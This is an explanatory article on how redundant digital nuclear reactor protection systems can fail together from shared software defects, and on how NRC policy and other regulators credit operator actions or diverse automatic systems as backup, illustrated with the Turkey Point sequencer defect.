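# Manual operator actions as backup against common-cause failure of digital safety systems

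## Why redundant digital protection can fail all at once

A nuclear power reactor has a protection system, separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day, that shuts the reactor down and keeps it cool when something goes wrong. Older plants use relays and analog circuits for this. Newer and refurbished plants use several sets of computers, so that the reactor stays protected if one set fails. But if every set runs the same software, one hidden mistake in it can disable them all together. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one shared cause makes several redundant systems fail at once.

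One defence is a second automatic system of a different design, and another is the control room crew. A regulator may let the plant's safety analysis rely on the operators if they can tell that the automatic protection has not worked and still have time to start the pumps and close the valves by hand. Engineers call this a credited manual action, and the plant's owner has to show that people can carry it out reliably in the time available. Copies of one AI model also share its errors, and people often propose a human overseer as the backup there too.

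Nuclear plants are still moving from analog to digital protection, and much of the US fleet runs on analog controls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) first allowed an operating US plant to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one when it approved a new protection system for the two reactors at Limerick, in Pennsylvania.

### What the protection system does

Radioactive decay in a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so protection has two parts. The first is the reactor trip, or scram, which rapidly inserts neutron-absorbing control rods into the core to end the chain reaction. The second is a group of functions that American engineers call engineered safety features. Pumps inject emergency cooling water, valves close the pipes leading out of the containment building, and emergency generators start. *Method for Performing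 Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes the purpose of these features as removing heat and keeping intact the three barriers between the fuel and the public, which are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor vessel and the containment.

A sensor measures a condition such as reactor coolant pressure, and a computer compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the reading is past the limit, the computer sends a signal to trip the reactor. The path from the sensor to that signal is called a channel. Channels are grouped into divisions, which are separate, redundant sets of equipment. Each division has its own sensors and power supply and can perform a safety function by itself.

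In a plant with four divisions and two-out-of-four voting, the reactor trips as soon as any two divisions send a trip signal. This is a compromise between unnecessary trips and failures to trip. If one signal were enough, any broken sensor could shut down the plant, and if all four were required, one failed division could block the trip. With two-out-of-four voting, the system still works when two divisions have failed, and a single false signal does not trip the reactor.

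Two-out-of-three voting is meant to keep a single false signal from tripping a reactor, but one is enough if a channel under test already counts as a vote to trip. The NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979) describes such a case at the Turkey Point plant in Florida. On August 3, 1979, technicians were testing one channel when a voltage spike produced a false signal on another, and a reactor at full power tripped.

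Voting among redundant divisions protects very well against random failures. Suppose, for illustration, that each division fails to respond on one demand in a thousand, and that the failures are independent. A two-out-of-four system fails to trip the reactor only if at least three divisions fail on the same demand. If p is the chance that one division fails, the probability of this is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about four in a billion.

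Suppose all four divisions run the same program, and a defect in it stops all of them on one demand in 100,000. That is a hundred times less often than any single division breaks down, but the defect is still about 2,500 times more likely than independent breakdowns to defeat the system. Adding a fifth or sixth division with the same program would not help, because redundancy protects only against failures that are independent.

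### Shared defects before and after software

Hardware can fail from a shared cause too. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes cases from American plants. At the Salem plant, the breakers that should have cut power to the control rods had unlubricated pivots and springs too weak to overcome the friction. Every breaker had the same mechanism, so none would open on low voltage. In a boiling-water reactor, 76 of 185 supposedly independent control rods failed to go all the way in. Given that last case, Preckshot's statement that analog systems could not fail all at once, because their shared failures came from slow processes such as corrosion, seems too strong.

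Wyman and Johnson observe that identical devices differ slightly in manufacture, surroundings and use, so a shared weakness usually makes them fail one after another. The failures look random, and maintenance staff have a chance to find the cause before the last device fails. Software copies, however, are exact, and the redundant computers receive nearly the same inputs at nearly the same time, so they reach the faulty instruction more or less together. Good quality control can even make a common-cause failure more certain, because it makes the units more alike.

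American regulators were worried about such failures well before computers entered protection systems. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC staff's current guidance for reviewing digital systems, traces the concern to early 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to check their designs systematically for such failures. In its general design criteria of 1971, the commission told applicants to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems, but said it had not yet worked out specific requirements for them.

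The first thorough treatment of common-cause failure concerned a computer-based design, the integrated protection system that Westinghouse proposed for a standard plant called RESAR-414. The system received preliminary approval in November 1978, and Westinghouse later recorded that the approval was conditional on the company proving the design. An advisory committee had asked the NRC staff to pay special attention to testing procedures and to harmful interactions between the control, trip and safety-feature functions. The NRC published its assessment, NUREG-0493, in March 1979. It looked for common-cause failures in that one design, but its method was general enough for later analysts to adapt to other manufacturers' systems.

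### Failing to start, and starting for no reason

The current guidance focuses on latent design defects, which are errors in design or software that stay undetected until particular conditions trigger them. Redundant divisions may be vulnerable if they share requirements or designs, run identical copies of software, or interact in ways that nobody has identified. Digital upgrades can increase the risk of unidentified interactions, because functions that once had their own cabinets may now share a network, a controller or a power supply.

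A triggered defect can stop a safety function from starting when the plant needs it. This failure matters only when there is a demand for the function, so the analyst assumes it occurs together with an accident or a lesser disturbance. A triggered defect can also cause spurious operation, in which equipment starts, stops or moves without a demand. In that case, the analyst treats the spurious operation as the initiating event.

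Wyman and Johnson report a software error that caused a spurious trip at the South Texas plant before its first chain reaction. Software that averaged coolant temperatures gave 568°F for one channel when the true figure was 530°F, and that channel signaled a trip. Maintenance work had already put another channel in the tripped state, so the signal completed the vote and tripped the reactor protection system. This error was in the safe direction, but one that made hot coolant look cool would have gone unnoticed until the trip was needed.

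### Why testing does not find everything

Testing may be able to remove every software defect from a very simple device. However, the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) concluded that most practical digital systems cannot be tested exhaustively, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agrees in its guidance. Ten sensor readings with 4,096 possible values each allow about 10³⁶ combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 4 × 10²² years. Even that would not cover variations in the order and timing of the signals, or in the data the computer has stored from earlier. Testers therefore choose representative cases and assume that the rest behave like them, so a latent defect survives testing where that assumption is wrong.

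This happened at Turkey Point. In an accident, a controller called a sequencer starts the emergency pumps and fans in a set order to avoid overloading the electrical supply. The plant's two reactors had four sequencers in total, installed around 1991 and all running the same software. Each tested itself continually in a cycle of sixteen steps, each lasting about an hour. A real emergency signal was meant to end the test and start the equipment.

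On November 3, 1994, an emergency cooling pump did not start during a planned test. Florida Power & Light, the plant's owner, explained the failure in its report to the NRC, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995). While a sequencer tests itself, a block keeps the test from starting real pumps. In five of the sixteen test steps, a real emergency signal arriving more than fifteen seconds into the step cleared the test but not the block, and the signal itself could then keep the block in place. So with self-testing switched on, each sequencer was out of action for about five hours in every sixteen.

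The same thing had happened to a different pump in May 1994. *Meeting Summary* (Herschoff, 1994), an NRC letter about the enforcement conference that followed, includes the company's account. According to that account, engineers could not reproduce the fault, they replaced two suspect relays, and the next tests passed. They had mistaken a design defect in all four sequencers for a random hardware fault in one.

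According to the company's slides, the reviewers missed it because they had checked the logic in two states, testing and responding to real signals, but not the transition between them. NRC inspectors called the inadequate review and testing of the design change an apparent violation.

The four sequencers did not fail together that day. All were running self-tests, but a second pump on the same reactor started normally, presumably because its sequencer had reached a different step. The four test cycles were out of sync more by luck than by design. The company estimated that if they had been synchronized, all four sequencers would have been out of action about a third of the time.

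Consultants who then reviewed the software found another error. It could stop the containment spray pumps from starting automatically if a high-pressure signal arrived within a window of about 60 milliseconds, some thirteen seconds into an accident. The company judged the error to have minimal safety significance because the window was narrow and operators could still start the pumps by hand. It also thought that even sophisticated timing equipment would be unlikely to show the failure repeatedly. An ordinary test programme would have been unlikely to find the error.

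### Beyond the design basis

A plant's design basis is the set of events the plant must be designed and built to withstand. It includes single random failures, because they are likely to happen at some point in the plant's life. Since 1993 the NRC has classed common-cause failures of digital systems as "beyond design-basis" events, which its glossary describes as possible but too unlikely to be fully considered in the design. In 2026 the NRC proposed adding definitions of both kinds of event to its regulations.

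According to the same guidance, however, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, so nobody has measured the rarity that the label implies. In practice, the label determines how strictly owners must analyse the failure. They still have to examine the consequences, but they may use best-estimate analysis, which calculates the plant's behaviour from realistic rather than deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Under realistic assumptions, the plant usually takes longer to reach its limits, which matters a great deal if an operator has to act as the backup.

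### The crew as the backup

The control room crew is a small team of trained operators who watch the plant's displays and alarms. After a trip, they follow emergency operating procedures, which are written steps for what to check and do. Preckshot counts their displays and controls as the slowest and most flexible layer of a plant's defences. Operators depend on sensors, as automatic systems do, but with information, time and working controls they can respond to events that no designer specified. Where a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the NRC's four-point policy of 1993 requires a diverse means, which is equipment or an action that can do the same job and is unlikely to fail from the same cause. NRC staff accept manual action as a diverse means if the operators have enough time and information. Manual action is attractive because a person does not run the defective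 program.

Under Turkey Point's procedures, crews can respond to a failed automatic start without suspecting the software or diagnosing the failure. Step 4 after a trip is to check whether emergency injection has started or is needed. Step 8 is to check that the pumps are running and to start them by hand if they are not. Crews know the first fourteen steps by heart.

Manual backup is difficult because operators may have too little time to act. According to the National Research Council, designers typically automate a response unless operators would have tens of minutes to carry it out. A crew backing up the protection system therefore has to perform some of the actions that designers automated because people might be too slow.

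For a large pipe break at Turkey Point, the company's analysis allowed about four minutes to start the minimum set of pumps. On November 4 and 5, 1994, the company ran six crews through simulated accidents with failed sequencers. In the runs that matched the defect, the crews took 1 minute 54 seconds on average to start all the available equipment. The slowest took 3 minutes 15 seconds, which left only about 45 seconds to spare. The crews may well have known what to look for, because the drills took place within two days of the defect's discovery. In routine training that summer, fifteen crews had taken four to five minutes to line up all the required equipment after a sequencer failure. However, that training simulated an accident that also cut off outside power, and the four-minute limit applied only to the minimum set.

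## How to assess a plant's defences against a shared software fault

After a test exposed a shared defect at Turkey Point, engineers worked out what it could do. An owner who wants to install a digital protection system has to do similar work in advance, for defects that nobody has found, through a diversity and defence-in-depth assessment. The assessment takes the events in the plant's safety analysis one at a time and shows whether the plant would stay within set limits if a common-cause failure disabled or misdirected the digital system. If the plant would exceed those limits in an event, some other means has to perform the digital system's safety function.

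Most of the method comes from Preckshot's 1994 report, NUREG/CR-6303. NRC staff judge the finished assessment against Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, which they issued in May 2024.

### The four points of US policy

The NRC's commissioners set the policy behind these assessments in 1993 and expanded it in May 2023. In the version that the NRC staff now apply, it has four points:

1. The applicant assesses the plant's defences with the new digital system in place, and shows that it has identified and addressed the vulnerabilities to common-cause failure. The depth of the assessment has to match the system's importance to risk.
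2. The applicant analyses each postulated failure with best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. The applicant shows that it can reasonably prevent or mitigate each failure, or that the failure is not significant to risk. If it can show neither, it must provide a diverse means, which may be automatic or manual.
4. The control room has displays and controls, independent of the digital system and diverse from it, for starting the most critical safety functions by hand. The applicant may propose another approach if the plant is equally safe with it.

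The 1993 wording was stricter. According to the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, an applicant had to analyse every postulated failure using best-estimate methods and provide a diverse means even where the failure added little to the plant's risk.

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to add a risk-informed route based on probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often accidents would damage the reactor core or release radioactive material. An applicant can now use such an assessment to argue that a failure matters too little to need a diverse backup, or that other design measures are enough, even for the most important protection systems. Dorman's staff thought it impractical to extend this flexibility to the fourth point,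 but the commissioners allowed alternatives there too.

### Ranking the system

The assessment starts by ranking the plant's digital systems by safety significance, because fully assessing every device would waste effort. The NRC staff use three categories. Systems of high safety significance include the reactor trip system and the system that starts the engineered safety features. Failure of these systems could lead directly to an accident with unacceptable consequences if nothing else provided their function.

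The middle category includes equipment that supports a safety function indirectly, such as a chiller that cools the control room. If the chiller fails, the staff can cool the room some other way or shut the plant down. The lowest category covers equipment outside the formal safety class that contributes little to plant safety and cannot change the reactor's power.

Every system in the high category needs a detailed assessment. An owner can skip this assessment for a device in the lowest category only if an analysis shows that the device's failure, including spurious operation, cannot disable a safety function or put the plant in a state from which it could not reasonably recover. The device must also have no connection to anything more important.

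If two systems exchange data or share equipment, the analyst assesses both by the standard for the more important one. Control equipment that runs the plant day to day belongs in the highest category if a trip signal can reach the final device only through it.

### Dividing it into blocks

Nobody can list every error that a program might contain, so Preckshot divides the system into blocks. A block is the smallest part of the system for which an analyst can credibly assume that a failure inside it will not spread to other equipment. It might be a computer, a data network or a programmable logic controller, which is an industrial computer that operates equipment such as pumps and valves. The analyst examines what happens to the plant when a block's outputs are wrong, without considering how the block failed.

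The hard part is drawing the boundaries. Separate power supplies and electrical isolation contain physical faults fairly well, but software faults can travel as data. One computer can stop another by sending it a value it cannot handle, or by not sending a value it is waiting for. Designers sometimes argue that the operating system keeps two programs on one computer independent, but Preckshot considers this hard to defend because the separation then depends on the operating system's own software. He treats all the circuit cards that share a connector board as a single block.

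Preckshot also held that a block could not consist of software alone. The NRC staff now allow software-only blocks. For example, a voting routine shared by several functions can be a block, and if it fails, all of those functions fail.

### Which blocks would fail together

The analyst next decides which blocks to treat as identical. Computers count as identical if they do the same job in each of four divisions, with the same hardware and similar inputs, so the analyst assumes they all fail. Two blocks may count as diverse if they differ enough, and Preckshot sorts the relevant differences into six kinds.

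| Kind of diversity | A strong difference | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An analog circuit and a computer | Different designs may still use similar elements |
| Equipment | Fundamentally different computers from different makers | Two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under their own labels |
| Functional | Control rods and injected boron, which both stop the chain reaction | One system may trip when power comes on and another when it goes off, but in software that difference can be a single instruction |
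| Human | Separate companies design the two systems | A company new to nuclear protection may make basic errors |
| Signal | Neutron levels and coolant pressure | Sensors for pressure and water level may rely on the same physical effect |
| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Programmers working from the same requirements may make similar mistakes |

Diversity is easier to show when an analog system backs up a digital one than when both systems are digital. If two digital systems use computers from different manufacturers, Preckshot would still look for either different software or a combination of different functions and different signals. If one developer builds both systems on similar equipment, Preckshot would probably want different software and a difference in either function or signal. Using a different programming language adds little diversity, because modern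 languages have so much in common.

Engineers have tried to put numbers on these judgements. *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) sets out baseline diversity criteria and a method for scoring how much diversity a system has. The NRC staff tell reviewers not to base a decision on the score alone, because nobody has benchmarked the method. A high score means that two systems differ in many ways, but it does not measure how much less often they would fail together. The six kinds of diversity also overlap. A different processor usually requires a different compiler, so adding up separate ratings could count one difference twice.

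### Assuming the failure and calculating the result

The analyst now assumes that one set of identical blocks fails in every division at once. Preckshot has strict rules for this. All of a failed block's outputs take the most harmful credible values. Other blocks work correctly but respond to any false signals they receive. The failure stays hidden until an event calls for the function. Self-diagnosis does not reveal it, because the analyst assumes that self-diagnosis detects only the malfunctions its designers anticipated.

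The analyst repeats this for each set of blocks and each event in the safety analysis. There are typically 20 or 30 events, so ten sets of blocks would give 200 to 300 combinations. Preckshot records them on one chart per event, with a column for each failure. The lower part of each column shows which signal, if any, would still start each protective action.

For each combination, the analyst examines the plant's layers of defence. Preckshot lists four: the ordinary control system, which corrects most disturbances; the trip system; the engineered safety features; and the operators, with their displays and manual controls.

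The control system is not built to the standards of safety equipment, but it may compensate for a rare failure of the protection system if it is still working after that failure. It can also make matters worse. For example, if it shares a water-level sensor with the trip system and the sensor reads too high, the control system reduces the flow of water, the real level falls, and the trip system does not detect the drop. Preckshot therefore has the analyst check that connections between the four layers leave at least two of them unimpaired.

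The analyst can be much less conservative in calculating the plant's response than in making assumptions about the failure. The analyst may start from realistic power, temperature and pressure, and may count on any equipment that the failure does not affect. The analyst also does not have to add an unrelated second event. For a loss of outside power, for example, the NRC staff do not expect the analyst to assume a pipe break as well.

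The result has to stay within limits that depend on how likely the event is:

- For events that operators should expect during the plant's life, such as a turbine trip, the release must not exceed 10 percent of the applicable radiation dose guideline. The primary coolant pressure boundary, meaning the reactor vessel and the pipes and components that hold the reactor's coolant under pressure, must stay intact.
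- For postulated accidents, the release must not exceed the full guideline. The accident must not violate the integrity of the coolant boundary or of the containment.

The basic guideline in US regulations is 25 rem for a person who spends two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area, and the limit for expected events is a tenth of that, 2.5 rem. For accidents that begin with a broken coolant pipe, the condition on the coolant boundary presumably means no further damage. These limits are looser than the ones the plant must meet when its protection works, and they allow some fuel damage as long as releases stay low enough.

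### One event worked through

Suppose the main feedwater pumps stop at a pressurized-water reactor. These pumps supply the steam generators, where water boils and carries heat away from the reactor coolant. As the steam generators empty, the coolant gets hotter and its pressure rises. The reactor should trip, and another source of cooling should take over.

Preckshot includes charts from an in-progress analysis of a design of this type. Designers later resolved many weaknesses like those in the charts by changing a design or supplying better information about it, but the charts still show how the reasoning works.

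First, the analyst assumes that the blocks monitoring the steam generators' water level fail in all four divisions. The trip function still works, because the design can also trip on high coolant pressure or high coolant temperature, and both rise in this event. But the trip probably comes later than it normally would, so the analyst has to calculate whether it comes soon enough.

Next, the analyst assumes that the Global Trip subsystem, which is present in every division, fails. Without it, no automatic signal, whether from water level, pressure or temperature, can trip the reactor. In the chart summarizing the results for this design, nearly all of the 22 event rows show a failure to trip. Operators could still trip the reactor manually because their signal does not pass through Global Trip.

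The same design has two weak points in its emergency cooling. If the subsystem that decides when to start the cooling fails, operators can still start it by hand. But if the logic controllers that pass on the commands fail, neither the automatic signal nor the operators' signal reaches the equipment, even if the crew acts correctly and in time. The NRC staff therefore check that any manual control in the assessment connects to the equipment downstream of the parts that could fail.

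In the Global Trip failure, the reactor is still producing power while the steam generators are running dry. If a realistic calculation shows that the coolant pressure would damage the boundary, the plant fails the test for this combination, and something else has to trip the reactor before the pressure gets that high.

### Ruling the failure out

Before adding a backup, the owner can try to show that a common-cause failure needs no further consideration. One way is to build diversity into the digital system. Each diverse part must be able to perform every safety function alone, and the parts cannot share a power supply, memory, communication module or maintenance tool whose failure would disable both.

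Another way is testing. Under the NRC staff's standard, the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the program, and every change from one mode of operation to another. For analog inputs, they must include every combination over the full operating range, as well as readings above and below it. The tested system must accurately represent the one the owner will install, and testers must check every output against an answer fixed in advance. The only exception is for unused inputs that the system can force to a safe value.

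A very simple device can meet the standard. A voter with four on/off inputs and no memory has 16 input combinations and 240 possible changes between them, and a test rig could go through all of them in seconds. Most protection systems have far too many combinations for that, so they need another defence against a shared software fault. Testing changes of mode is still useful for systems that cannot meet the whole standard, since reviewers at Turkey Point missed a defect in such a change.

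An owner may also propose another technique, such as the staff's example of a watchdog timer, which puts equipment in a safe state if the computer stops sending regular signals. The timer must work independently of the computer's software. It would detect a program that freezes, but perhaps not one that keeps running and calculates the wrong answer. Preckshot warned that such timers were hard to build reliably.

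For systems outside the high category, the staff accept a qualitative assessment. The owner uses the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience to argue that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the other failures in the plant's safety analysis. This assessment is much less rigorous than testing or diversity, and the staff do not consider it sufficient for a reactor trip system.

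### Providing a backup, or accepting the failure

If the owner cannot rule out the failure, it can mitigate the consequences with a diverse means. The NRC staff recognize three kinds: an existing plant system, a manual action, or a new automatic system. For the missing reactor trip, one candidate is the equipment that many plants have for an anticipated transient without scram, an expected disturbance in which the control rods fail to go in. The owner would have to show that this equipment responds to the event in question and does not share the defect.

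The backup can protect the plant by performing a different function from the failed system, provided that analysis shows the result is within limits. It can be outside the formal safety class, but it must be good enough to work in the conditions of the event. Ordinary control equipment in continuous use needs no special quality standard, because a fault in it would normally be noticed. If the equipment usually stands idle, the owner has to demonstrate that it is reliable.

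The owner must show by a human factors evaluation that a manual action is feasible and reliable. It must also show that the operators' displays and controls are unlikely to fail from the same cause.

An owner can also leave a failure without a backup if the calculated consequences meet the dose and barrier limits, or can take the risk-informed route. In the simplest version of that route, the analyst assumes that the common-cause failure is certain and calculates how much more often core damage would occur. The failure is not significant to risk if the frequency of core damage rises by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material rises by less than one in ten million per year. Ordinary design and verification are then enough, as long as the plant keeps adequate safety margins and layers of defence.

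Analysts assume a shared software failure has a probability of one because they cannot estimate the real probability with confidence. According to Dorman, existing risk models lacked the detail to compare digital design techniques. His staff therefore said they could not approve a numerical claim that good design had made such a failure rarer in an important system. Under the 2024 guidance, an applicant may use a conservative probability below one but must justify it.

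The effect of assuming that the digital system is certain to fail depends on how often the plant needs the function. Suppose an accident that needs emergency cooling occurs once in a thousand years. To stay below the threshold, the plant's other defences must then fail less than once in a thousand attempts. A plant might manage that, but if it needs a reactor trip about once a year, the other defences must fail less than once in a million attempts, which is much harder to show. The risk-informed route is therefore likely to be most useful for functions that guard against rare events.

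The calculation can also become circular if the analyst treats operators as independent of the digital failure. Operators are often among the "other defences", but the failure may have disabled the displays or controls they need. The NRC staff require the calculation to include this dependence.

### What assessments can overlook

Shared resources are easy to miss because they often appear on drawings as minor parts. Two systems with different software may send their commands through the same type of priority module, a device that decides which command a pump or valve follows when it receives more than one. A defect in the module could defeat both the protection system and its backup. Networks and multifunction display stations create similar links. An analyst who studies only the main computers can wrongly conclude that two systems are independent.

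Assessments also often miss spurious operation, because assessors tend to look for actions that fail to happen. The NRC staff expect operators to notice most spurious operations, because the equipment's own instruments show that it has moved. But a hidden defect may cause a spurious operation only when a particular set of signals appears, so passing a startup test does not rule it out.

A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. If one division of emergency cooling starts and the displays falsely indicate that the whole system is running, a crew may take longer to discover the failure than if nothing had started. An assessment that considers only total failure could therefore overestimate how quickly operators would respond. The staff tell reviewers to consider both partial and total failures, each combined with false indications.

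False displays can also cause trouble when the protection system is working. Preckshot asks the analyst to consider whether a failed monitoring system could lead operators to take the plant outside its safe limits, and whether the automatic protection would then correct their mistake.

### The US rules in late 2026

The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. So far the changes have not replaced the 2023 policy or Revision 9 of the staff's guidance. The first major change to the reactor regulations under the order became final in October 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). This change lets applicants for commercial licences use evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized. It does not concern common-cause failure.

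Other changes are still proposals. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE Standard 603, an engineering standard for safety systems, for reactors of all types. The regulations have relied on the 1991 edition and an older standard. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a package of 17 measures. According to Power Magazine, it includes changes to siting criteria and more risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The package covers the part of the regulations from which Preckshot took his dose limits. Existing requirements apply until the NRC adopts a final rule.

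US owners can make some changes to a plant without the NRC's prior approval under 10 CFR 50.59. Some owners had understood earlier guidance to exclude replacements of the reactor trip system and the system that starts the engineered safety features. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the NRC called this a mistaken impression and proposed to remove the wording behind it in a draft that appeared in November 2026. The draft also makes clear that the guidance's qualitative assessment is meant to address common-cause failures of software.

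The comment period runs until about December 20, 2026, and NRC staff will then decide whether to issue the revision. An owner would still have to meet the conditions of 10 CFR 50.59. If a replacement met them, the staff would not review the assessment before installation, so finding an overlooked shared failure would depend more on the owner's engineers.

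## Choosing between an operator action and an automatic backup

When an assessment shows that a shared software failure would take the plant past its limits, the owner can rely on equipment the plant already has, install a second automatic system, or rely on the crew. The owner can also argue that the failure adds too little risk to need a backup. The available time often determines the choice, because nobody would rely on a person for a function the plant needs within seconds. But some functions can wait five or twenty minutes, and regulators differ on how much time the crew must have before a manual action is acceptable.

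### What speaks for each option

Existing equipment is usually the cheapest backup, because the plant already tests and maintains it. At Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina, Duke Power planned to replace analog protection with a digital system. Jones (2003), in *Defense in Depth and Diversity Assessment*, told the NRC that the plant's existing diverse scram system would deal with many of the transients and accidents. But a scram system can only shut the reactor down, so an owner whose plant has a gap in its emergency cooling needs another backup.

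A diverse actuation system is a second automatic system of a different design. It responds faster than people can and does not depend on a diagnosis of what has gone wrong. However, it needs its own cabinets, tests and spare parts, and it can act when no action is needed.

Starting a safety system when it isn't needed can be dangerous. An industry white paper that the NRC (2008) released with its staff's comments describes what can happen if emergency cooling starts by mistake while the reactor is at power. The injected water can fill the pressurizer, the tank that controls coolant pressure, and escape through the safety valves. If one of those valves sticks open, the plant has a loss-of-coolant accident. To prevent this, operators have to stop the injection or make another relief valve available, possibly in less than ten minutes.

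Designers therefore make the backup hard to set off. *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2018, describes nine designs. In Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, the backup has two subsystems and acts only when both call for the action.

If each subsystem has a 1 percent chance of sending a false signal and a 1 percent chance of missing a real demand, and these faults are independent, two subsystems that must agree will start equipment by mistake about once in 10,000 opportunities and miss about one real demand in 50. With the two-out-of-four voting that Mitsubishi chose for its US-APWR design, mistaken starts rise to about six in 10,000 and missed demands fall to about four in a million. Westinghouse's two-subsystem arrangement makes sense for a backup that the plant should hardly ever need, but it gives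 up a good deal of reliability to avoid false starts.

A designer can also set the backup's limits further out than the main system's, so that the main system acts first if it is working. Flamanville 3 in France is set up this way. The backup then responds later, so the analyst has to check that it still acts soon enough.

A credited manual action may add little equipment cost. Under the fourth point of US policy, the control room normally has independent displays and controls for the most critical functions anyway, and the owner may use them for the action. The owner must still pay for the analysis, simulator tests and training, and must keep checking the crews' performance for as long as the safety analysis relies on the action.

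A manual backup would give operators extra work at a bad time. The NRC's *Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Issues* (2007) points out that a common-cause failure could disable the automatic functions along with the instruments and controls that operators have trained on. Simulator training covers many emergencies, but a particular software failure is very hard to anticipate.

### The 30-minute criterion

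Under the 2007 interim guidance, operators could serve as the backup only for events in which the plant did not need the failed function for at least the first 30 minutes. If the plant needed it sooner, the staff expected a diverse automatic system. To rely on operators, the owner still had to show through a human factors analysis that the crew could perform the required actions, and had to provide information and controls that the failure would not affect. An owner could propose a different method but had to persuade the staff to accept it.

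The staff expected the criterion to simplify the safety review, improve the design process and give operators enough time to evaluate a dangerous situation. A simpler review benefits the regulator, but it isn't evidence that an operator with 25 minutes to act would fail. The staff's stronger argument was that, in probabilistic risk assessments, people fail much more often than digital equipment does. This favours an automatic backup only if its failures are largely independent of the first system's, which the owner has to prove.

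The staff knew that procedures at existing plants already called for some actions within 30 minutes, but said those procedures were unlikely to account for the full range of software failures. They also limited the criterion to functions that the protection system normally performs automatically, so operators could continue the follow-up work they had always done.

A fixed limit treats easy and difficult actions alike. Suppose one plant has 25 minutes to start a pump and its crews need six, while another has 40 minutes for a long sequence of steps and its crews need 35. The first plant's crews have 19 minutes to spare and the second's have only five, but under the 2007 criterion only the second plant could have relied on its operators.

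The industry answered in its white paper, which the staff reviewed in January 2008. The paper proposed to replace the fixed limit with a comparison of time available and time required, and it listed actions that the NRC had already approved at operating plants. Operators had less than 15 minutes for each of these:

- stopping the reactor coolant pumps when the coolant comes too close to boiling
- tripping the reactor by hand in some events where the automatic trip has failed
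- starting emergency feedwater after a break in a high-energy pipe
- isolating the affected steam generator, and tripping the reactor, after a steam or feedwater line breaks.

The NRC staff were not persuaded that the list proved much. One reviewer wrote that it was a set of durations and not a methodology. Another asked why a paper about software failures discussed actions for ordinary accidents. That objection is fair, because in an ordinary accident operators have the displays and alarms they are used to. The white paper acknowledged that an owner would have to show that the failure had not affected these, or that the alternatives were good enough. The list shows that the NRC was willing to trust operators with fast actions, but not how quickly operators act when a failure has changed what they can see.

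In the comments, a reviewer also asked "from what?" beside several of the times, which could be counted from the pipe break or from the alarm. If the first clear alarm comes eight minutes after the break, the crew has seven minutes left to act under a 15-minute limit counted from the break, or fifteen if the limit is counted from the alarm.

The staff's 2016 guidance on credited manual actions sets no fixed time limit. Reviewers compare the time available with the time the crew needs, and they look more closely at actions that must be taken quickly. The IAEA's safety guide on control systems takes the same approach, noting that uncertainty in the estimates matters more as the margin between the two times shrinks. The guide also recommends designing new plants to need no operator action during the first 30 minutes of a design-basis accident.

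### How other countries divide the work

According to the IAEA, some regulators accept a manual backup if the action is not needed within 30 minutes and a human factors analysis confirms that the crew can perform it. Others set the limit at 20 minutes. Some let operators back up the engineered safety features but not the reactor trip, and some set no restriction. Crews presumably respond about as quickly in one country as in another, so the two time limits probably reflect different degrees of caution more than different measurements.

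Three countries arrived at three different backups for the EPR, a large pressurized-water reactor of French and German origin. The reactor's protection system runs on a computer platform called Teleperm XS, and a second safety system runs on another, SPPA-T2000.

Flamanville 3 in France has no separate diverse actuation system. If the protection system fails, a second computer system performs the functions needed in the more frequent events. This arrangement depends on a detailed justification that the two platforms are different enough not to fail together. The designers also added five cabinets of equipment in case the second platform did not pass its qualification for nuclear use. The platform passed, and the cabinets stayed in the plant although the safety case no longer needs them.

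The designers of Olkiluoto 3 in Finland added a hardwired backup because they saw a licensing risk in relying entirely on digital systems. The backup trips the reactor and starts safety features without running software. It contains small programmable chips that come from the factory with fixed programs, so calling it "hardwired" is partly a matter of classification.

The British version has a non-computerised safety system that takes over if both computer platforms fail, a loss that the French safety case rules out. The designers introduced it to meet the British regulator's overall reliability targets, according to EDF and AREVA's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012).

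The table compares the division of work in some of the designs that the IAEA describes.

| Plant or design | What the automatic backup does | What operators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | Trips the reactor and starts safety features in the more frequent events | Carry out long-term actions after an accident from hardwired panels |
| Sizewell B, UK | Trips the reactor and starts safety features after the more frequent faults | Trip the reactor and start safety features by hand |
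| Novovoronezh 6, Russia | Performs the backup protection functions | Nothing, because the backup has no manual start |
| US-APWR, Mitsubishi's design for the US | Starts the functions needed within ten minutes | Take the actions needed after ten minutes |
| ABWR, Japan | Inserts the control rods by another route on high pressure or low water level | Scram the reactor, inject neutron absorber and start other safety functions |

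Japan relies on operators more than the other countries in the table do. Its regulations require a computer-based protection system to have a backup that works on a different principle, and an operator with a hardwired switch can meet that requirement. The Russian designers gave operators no role in their backup, which resets itself once its input signals return to normal.

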